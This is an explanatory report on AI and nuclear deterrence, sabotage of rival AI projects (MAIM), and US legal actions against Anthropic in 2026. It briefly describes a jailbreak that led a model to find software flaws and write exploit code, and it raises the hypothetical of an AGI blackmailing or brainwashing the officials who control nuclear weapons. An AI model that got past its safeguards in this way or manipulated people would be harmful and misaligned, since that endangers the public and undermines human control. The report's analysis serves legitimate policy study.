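Winter-Levy considers a cyberattack on command networks the most plausible way for AI to threaten a country's ability to launch a second strike, and the hardest to assess. AI already finds software flaws that people missed for decades. But nuclear command networks are among the best protected in the world. Governments keep much of the equipment disconnected from other networks and maintain several systems that run different software. An attacker could test its code only on a model of the target, built from whatever it knew about a highly secret system. If the other side discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

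Cutting communications would only delay retaliation. Fearon notes that the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side restored contact, and a British submarine commander could open the prime minister's letter without hearing from anyone.

Aschenbrenner imagines millions of mouse-sized drones that slip across the border and sabotage nuclear forces directly. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also worry that autonomous weapons could strike launchers and command posts very quickly. Such weapons would take much longer to appear than new software, and the attacker would have to get them into place undetected.

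### Can anyone say what a superintelligence could not do?

Fearon compares this debate to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If he proposes disconnecting the command network, someone replies that AGI could blackmail the people who run it, and if he proposes smuggling weapons past a missile shield, someone replies that AGI would detect the smugglers. Rendall and colleagues quote the view that a superintelligence would have powers traditionally ascribed to gods. They say humans asking whether it could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

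Fearon answers that some limits hold for any intelligence. Nothing will travel faster than light. If a general tosses a coin in private to choose between two plans, no computer can predict the result, because it lacks the information. Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be too complex for any possible computer, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

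These limits rule out only some methods of disarming a nuclear power. Fearon's countermeasures also address only threats that somebody has thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called harnessing atomic power "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard sketched the chain reaction that made it possible.

The gorilla argument shows that the probability is not zero, but it gives no reason to think it is high. Nobody knows the limits of the defender's AI either, and it may be better at hiding weapons than the attacker's AI is at finding them. A method beyond human understanding would also be hard to use, because a president would have to stake the country on an AI system's assurance that it would work, with no way to test it beforehand. A system that had been right about everything else for years might earn that trust,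 but probably not within months of its creation.

Fearon adds that if AGI really could do anything, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. The rational course would be to stop all work on it everywhere.

He concedes that he is not sure what anyone could do if AGI could brainwash or extort the people who control nuclear weapons. Brainwashing is far-fetched, but spies already blackmail officials, so this is probably the weakest point in his defence. Even so, an attacker would have to corrupt enough people in several separate commands without any of them reporting it.

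### What fear alone could do

A government can act without proof that its weapons are vulnerable. Russia and China have spent well over a decade adapting their nuclear forces to more accurate American weapons and better missile defences, according to the Center for Global Security Research's *2025 Net Assessment Workshop Summary* (2026). That supports Fearon's view that threatened states find countermeasures, but the countermeasures also worsen the security dilemma. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly concludes that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, but might lead to a destabilising arms race.

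Some precautions make an accidental war more likely. A state that fears for its launchers may keep moving them, which leads to more accidents. If it expects an attack on its leaders, it may let lower-ranking officers order a launch, and one of them could make a mistake. It may also plan to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack, even though the report could be false. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

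A little evidence suggests that uncertainty about AI doesn't by itself make officials reckless. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, describes a 2023 exercise in which 29 experienced national security professionals faced a fictional crisis with a nuclear rival. Some knew how advanced the rival's AI was and others did not, but the two groups' opening moves did not differ significantly. However, 29 people are too few to reveal a modest effect, and the scenario gave both countries a secure second strike, so participants had no reason to fear losing theirs.

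### Human control and the "dead hand"

A frightened state might also let machines make part of the decision to launch. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists what seven nuclear powers have said about this. It does not include Israel or North Korea.

| State | Position |
| --- | --- |
| United States | A human stays "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (2026) |
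| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role, with strict oversight by the highest leaders (2026) |
| China | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) and take ultimate responsibility (2025) |
| United Kingdom | Humans keep political control of nuclear weapons at all times, however the country uses AI (2022) |
| France | Humans control all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022, jointly with the United States and United Kingdom) |
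| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons remain under human control (2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over nuclear use and urges all nuclear powers to endorse it |

The American and French statements cover both the decision and the information that reaches the decision-maker, while the joint American and Chinese statement covers only the decision. The Pentagon counts a human as "in the loop" if the weapon needs that person to select and authorise its targets. A human "on the loop" can only step in to stop a machine that is already acting. The nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and are not discussing how to enforce the principle. Russia has opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition.

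The Soviet "dead hand" system, also called Perimeter, was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most later accounts, the leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and it would then check for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, a few officers in a bunker could order the launch. Perimeter therefore counts as having a human in the loop, even though the officers would have known little beyond the system's output.

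A system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter, designed to ensure retaliation even if the country's leaders are killed, can give those leaders less reason to fire at the first uncertain warning. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter anyone who didn't know about it. CSIS warns that an attack that blinds an opponent's networks could set off such a system, even if the attacker wanted only a limited war.

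Outsiders would struggle to check whether a state had built something similar with AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could change the software that interprets its warning signals the day after the inspectors left. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) therefore favours limits that states impose on themselves.

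## Would a state attack or sabotage a rival's AI project?

If a state feared a rival's AI, it could try to wreck the rival's project before it succeeded. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged that a war over this was unlikely. But they thought a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. RAND published a version of the study, with the same two conclusions, as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

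*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the study's four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems.

The expected shift in power depends on how fast AI spreads. If it spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up. If AI improved itself and then changed the military balance very quickly, that state might expect to stay behind for good. An attack could more easily stop an AGI project that needs a few enormous data centres than one spread over many sites, so the study recommends dispersed and hardened data centres with spare capacity.

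The main restraint between nuclear powers is the risk of a general war, which could bring about the destruction the attacker feared. Whether a state expects conflict with its rival matters just as much, and most countries would never consider an attack because they expect no such conflict. France, for example, would also fall far behind if the United States built superintelligence, but nobody expects it to attack American data centres.

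All four variables affect the odds of an attack through what leaders believe. The study found the odds highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the same pattern in a RAND exercise, where participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Clark points out that people who convince governments that AGI will be immensely powerful may also be making an attack more likely.

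A state with a monopoly on AGI would be more likely to attack than a state without it. One plausible reason is that it would already know what AGI can do and could use it to make an attack cheaper and more precise. A state without AGI would have to guess what AGI can do, and would be attacking a stronger opponent.

Some Americans are already considering attacks by the leading state. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that American officials rehearse deciding whether, when and how to step in if China came close to AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, wants the government to study options up to military strikes on Chinese data centres. This is outside advice, not a government plan. CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength. If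 that takes years, there is much less reason to strike early.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal on sabotage is mainly about a state that is falling behind. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt at AI dominance.

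Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reasoned that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could overpower all others, and would endanger them if it lost control. Other states would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, and would disable the project rather than wait. Since large AI projects are easy to sabotage, no state could count on finishing a bid for dominance. They thought the leading AI powers were already in this position, even though no government had announced a policy of sabotaging rivals' projects.

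A state trying to stop a rival's AI project would start with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally threats to things unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to stop and shows the attacker whether those measures are enough.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China would then act and delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives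 about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as described.

Delaney's figures also imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. On these estimates, sabotage leads to confrontation in two cases for every three in which it leads to restraint. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, but anyone who thinks sabotage is likely needs to explain what happens if the victim refuses to back down.

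### Seeing the rival's progress

AI progress may be harder to see than a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a project could hide in concealed data centres or spread its training over many sites. Even if the project worked in the open, a foreign government might not be able to tell how dangerous its AI was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same objection.

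Even AI developers have trouble judging their own progress. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute observes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that they can't predict, for example, how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a model can improve a great deal after its initial training. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to work from stolen documents and intercepted messages.

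In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax, and that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology even when much less is at stake. They are probably right about anything a laboratory writes down, such as how many chips it uses or how much of its research it has automated. But spies can't learn from a laboratory what it doesn't know itself, and as Delaney says, it is much harder to predict what an unprecedented technology will do than to follow its development.

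Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and inspections would let it see only after the threat had worked. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else that the rival values, but that would be closer to blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

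### Knowing where the line is

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They expect the recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and interfere. Abecassis thinks it might go too fast for that. A government that waited until the recursion had begun would be reacting at the last possible moment.

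Laboratories will probably reach full automation gradually, so a worried foreign government would find it hard to choose when to act. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem", in which each step is too small to justify an attack. At Anthropic, for example, Claude came to lead about a quarter of the research over six months of 2026. A state also can't easily forbid only the dangerous abilities. Abecassis points out that a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, so a limit on AI research ability would also have to stop much ordinary progress.

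Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still restrains Russia.

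These comparisons are less helpful than they seem. A country's ordinary activities don't bring it close to launching a devastating attack on the American power grid, whereas frontier laboratories are deliberately moving toward automated research and expect to profit from it. American policy on Taiwan is also ambiguous, but mainly about what the United States would do, since everyone would recognise a full-scale invasion. With AI, governments might disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line.

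### Delay or destruction

A threat can deter by denial, which means convincing the other side that its project will fail, or by punishment, which means making it suffer even if the project succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that a state which gives up its project to avoid sabotage has lost the project anyway, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed.

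If continuing a project costs 1 and success is worth 20, continuing is worthwhile on average unless sabotage has more than a 95 percent chance of stopping the project (0.05 × 20 = 1). If sabotage would work only half the time, the expected gain from continuing is 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 9, so the saboteur would also have to threaten punishment worth more than 9, which is more than nine times the cost of continuing. Abecassis notes that cautious leaders might give up sooner than these averages suggest. Even so, sabotage has to be more reliable when superintelligence seems more valuable.

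Attacks and sabotage probably can't reliably stop a rival's AI project. If a training run goes wrong, developers can return to an earlier saved version of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably reached only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected, according to Abecassis. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

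Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than this. The largest data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that a laboratory needs to stay competitive.

Robert Johnson thought that delaying China's nuclear bomb by four or five years would not justify an attack. In AI, even a much shorter delay could be tempting. Setting American projects back by six months would be about twice the gap between the best Chinese open-weight model and the best public American ones, so China might come out ahead if it kept working in the meantime. But the United States would then see a rival using sabotage to overtake it, and would have strong reason to retaliate with sabotage of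 its own. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to compromise if China limited its own development too.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage could be useful even if it didn't stop a project. The threat of it might steer a rival away from the riskiest methods or force it to spend money on protection. If the rival then hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate, they argue, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. This last inference is dangerous because a state might harden its data centres simply in response to threats of attack, as in a security dilemma.

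### Keeping the conflict limited

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating reply. Mazarr argues that this balance held because both sides could survive a first strike, so neither gained by attacking, whereas MAIM requires both sides to remain vulnerable and keep threatening to attack. Since nobody would know when the critical moment had come, Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

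Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ, and instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear bomb. But unlike Iran, China and the United States could respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so an attack meant only to slow AI research might look like the start of a wider war.

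Covert sabotage seems safer for the attacker because the victim may not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage deters states whether or not anyone can trace it. Even if they are right, a victim who can't identify the saboteur may retaliate against the wrong country, or may mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming their proposal for dangers that come from the AI race itself. They argue that if states are going to fear each other's AI anyway, it is better for them to discuss their red lines and escalate in steps. This is a good argument for talking but a weaker one for threatening sabotage, because a declared threat gives armed forces a reason to prepare attacks they might otherwise not have planned.

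In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. In their earlier critique of MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney had written that people saw missile attacks on data centres as "beyond the pale". The strikes suggest that this taboo is weaker than they thought, at least in wartime. The strikes also show that a state may attack an American company's property in a third country, where the risk of escalation is lower than in the United States.

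But the strikes are poor evidence for MAIM. Iran was already fighting the United States, so it did not have to decide whether an AI project was worth starting a war over. The buildings belonged to a cloud business that rents out computing power, so bombing them was more like bombing a port or a refinery than a laboratory on the verge of superintelligence. A peacetime strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be much more serious.

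### The closing window

Mazarr points out that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent an attack. Rivals that wanted to sabotage its project would have to act before then, even if they were still unsure whether the danger was real.

A simple example shows how strong this pressure can be. A state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival's project will lead to its subjugation, which it counts as a loss of 100. Attacking costs K. An attack now has an 80 percent chance of stopping the project. In six months the state will know whether the project is dangerous, but by then an attack will have only a 40 percent chance of working. Its expected losses are:

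- if it attacks now, K + 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = K + 6
- if it waits and attacks only a dangerous project, 0.3 × (K + 0.6 × 100) = 0.3K + 18

Attacking now is better if K is below about 17, even though the project is probably harmless. If the chance of success stayed at 80 percent, the expected loss from waiting would be only 0.3K + 6, and waiting would always be the better choice. Since the danger is the same in both cases, the state has a reason to attack before it knows whether the project is dangerous only because its chance of success is shrinking.

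Israel faced a deadline of this kind at Osirak because it wanted to bomb the reactor before it held fuel. American officials, by contrast, had more than a year to decide against attacking China. With AI, a government might have much less time, and its rival could shorten that time further by protecting the data centres.

The two camps give opposite advice on whether to protect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. The RAND researchers favour protection. Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and defend parts of the AI industry, and wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI industries. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. Its goal is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, rather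 than to win the race or slow it down.

Both sides may be right, but about different stages of construction. A rival has little to gain by attacking a country's data centres once they form a well-protected network, but while that network is half built, the rival can see that it is running out of time to attack. The safest time to build is before anyone thinks superintelligence is close. That time may already have passed if the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

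Mazarr doubts that states will have only a limited time to stop a rival's AI project. On this view, superintelligence will probably come in many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others, so no single advance would give anyone complete dominance. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts also see a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. The acceleration that METR has since measured at Anthropic makes the gradual path somewhat less likely, but a laboratory can speed up without causing a sudden jump in military power. Governments that share Mazarr's view will feel no pressure to act before a deadline, even if one exists.

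Abecassis would deal with the window by drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments can watch factories and buildings more easily than software, and they would have more time to respond. Some of the benefits of advanced AI would take longer to arrive, but states might accept the delay if they feared the technology itself as well as each other. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modelled the race with game theory and found that including dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

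### Taiwan

China could badly damage American AI without attacking the United States. Most of the chips in American data centres come from factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade or invasion would cut off the supply, and China could present either as settling an old dispute. The United States would then have to decide whether to fight for a territory it has not clearly promised to defend since its defence treaty with Taiwan ended in 1980.

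American limits on chip exports could make this more tempting, because a state that can't buy the best chips loses less if nobody else can buy them either. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a simulation in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, a stricter policy than the United States has actually adopted, and the moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of an invasion.

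A blockade of Taiwan might not stop an intelligence explosion, though, because it would cut off new chips but leave those already in American data centres running. If better software alone can keep speeding up research, the United States might reach superintelligence with the chips it has. If progress needs a constant supply of new chips, a blockade would work much better, but AI would then advance more slowly and China would have less reason to hurry.

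Chinese leaders might not reason this way, and they have other motives for taking Taiwan, but AI could still affect when they act or how far the fighting spreads. Delaney notes that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once a war over Taiwan had begun. Sabotage that was too risky in peacetime might then seem like a minor escalation.

The timing of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could also depend on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which is building factories in Arizona. As they expand, a blockade would do less harm to American AI, which gives China a reason to act soon. But the United States would also have less reason to defend the island for the sake of its chips, which gives China a reason to wait.

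## What legal powers could governments use, and how have they used them so far?

A government that fears AI can act against companies in its own country with far less risk of war than if it sabotaged a rival country's companies. American law matters most because the three companies with the strongest public models are American. Congress has passed no general law for approving or stopping frontier models, so officials have turned to older laws written to deal with microchips, untrustworthy suppliers and atomic bombs. In 2026, the Trump administration used two kinds of power against Anthropic.

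### The American statutes

The table runs roughly from mildest to strongest, judging by what Congress designed each law to do.

| Law | What it permits | Who decides | What courts can review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Requiring a licence to send technology abroad or release it to foreign nationals | Commerce Department | Whether an order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution |
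| Supply-chain risk laws (2010 and 2018) | Excluding a supplier from sensitive government systems | Defense secretary or, under the 2018 law, the head of any agency | Evidence, procedure and constitutional rights |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Putting defence orders ahead of a company's other customers, and demanding information | President, usually through departments | Whether an order fits the statute; judges usually defer on what defence needs |
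| Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | Withholding a patent and forbidding the inventor to disclose the invention | Patent office, on the word of a defence agency | Mainly the inventor's compensation |
| Atomic Energy Act (1946) | Keeping atomic information secret from its creation, and state ownership of bomb material | Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body | Prosecutions, and requests to block publication |

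The export control law treats an engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk as having exported it to China. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also send one company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence for something the company used to do freely. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal journal Just Security. A wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison, so companies comply before contesting a letter. They also have fewer grounds for a challenge than usual, because Congress exempted these decisions from the ordinary court review in which a judge can overturn an agency's decision as unreasonable.

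Two statutes let the government exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". The older one, section 3252 of the defense code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Before using it, the defense secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering what "any person" might do to a product. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hears challenges to exclusions under this law.

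In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the information-gathering power of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is unclear whether the Act could force a laboratory to supply a model without its usual limits, let alone train a new one. Current rules let a company refuse a priority order for something it doesn't supply, and a laboratory could argue that it has never sold an unrestricted model.

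The Invention Secrecy Act lets the US government impose secrecy orders even on inventions it neither paid for nor owns. Each order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. Roughly 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. In 1978 the government imposed one on an encryption device that the computer scientist George Davida had designed at the University of Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months after protests. The Act would give officials little control over AI, because it works through patent applications and AI laboratories keep many of their most valuable methods as trade secrets.

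The Atomic Energy Act went further by making information about how to make atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, without an official having to classify it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Congress allowed the death penalty for people who passed it on with intent to harm the United States. A new version of the Act in 1954 let private companies into nuclear power but kept the secrecy rule. The best-known test came in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had never had access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether Congress can automatically make a private person's ideas secret.

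Congress would have to pass a new law to treat AI research this way, and that law would be much harder to enforce because thousands of people in many countries already know how to train large AI models. In 1946, almost everyone who knew how to build an atomic bomb had worked on the wartime project.

### What a president cannot do alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute allowed it. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize property in labour disputes and had decided against it. The Defense Production Act then contained a procedure for taking property, but the government considered it too slow. Eight weeks after Truman's order, the Supreme Court ruled by six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had exceeded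 his powers, and he gave the mills back.

Judges today rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in that case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. A president who wants to control AI therefore has a strong reason to find a statute to cite, however old. The two sides then argue in court over whether the statute covers what the government did, a question raised in both of Anthropic's disputes.

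### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release.

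On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night, announced that it would have to disable both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Chow (2026) noted in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

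Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, and by Anthropic's account officials had presented evidence only verbally. The officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help from other models despite the order. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it.

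In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm this, and said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had done the evaluation. Anthropic reports that the centre tested both the original and improved safeguards for Fable 5 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but they leave it unclear what the government knew on 12 June that justified acting that evening.

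The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for using the second provision. But it finds no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

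It is unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a request over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or the code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The government might reply that access gives away some of the technology, since a rival can train its own model on a huge number of Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code. The government would have a stronger case for applying export rules to the weights themselves, and so to any foreign employees who handle them.

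On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked, among other things, whether other public models had the same abilities, whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would take to lift the order. On 23 June, a legal software company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

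On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that the National Security Agency was among the users that had lost access. On 30 June he told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)), and Fable 5 became available again the next day. The government dropped the order a week after the customer sued, so the court had very little time to consider whether the order was legal.

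Anthropic had made concessions by then. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Some of these measures extended work it was already doing. Anthropic also started working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, since companies and governments had no agreed way to decide when one calls for action.

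The order affected other companies too. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said it didn't want such reviews to become the long-term default. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at [its] disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. The scheme is still formally voluntary, but a company that declines to take part now has reason to fear receiving a letter from BIS.

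### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon when Lutnick's letter arrived. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The contract ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all AI contracts.

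Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what followed. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that one threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

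Amodei refused. In a social media post on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official whose four-page memorandum justified it, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

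Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports identified that operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

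The government had relied on both supply-chain statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In the California case, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 did not apply. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it runs on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before using it. The section also does not let a secretary forbid defence contractors to do unrelated business with a supplier.

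On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, by two to one, under the 2018 law. The majority read it to cover anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as saying the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority said it didn't matter that Anthropic has no off switch, because the company shapes every new version through training and the Pentagon can't use an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was about deceptive acts such as sabotage. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

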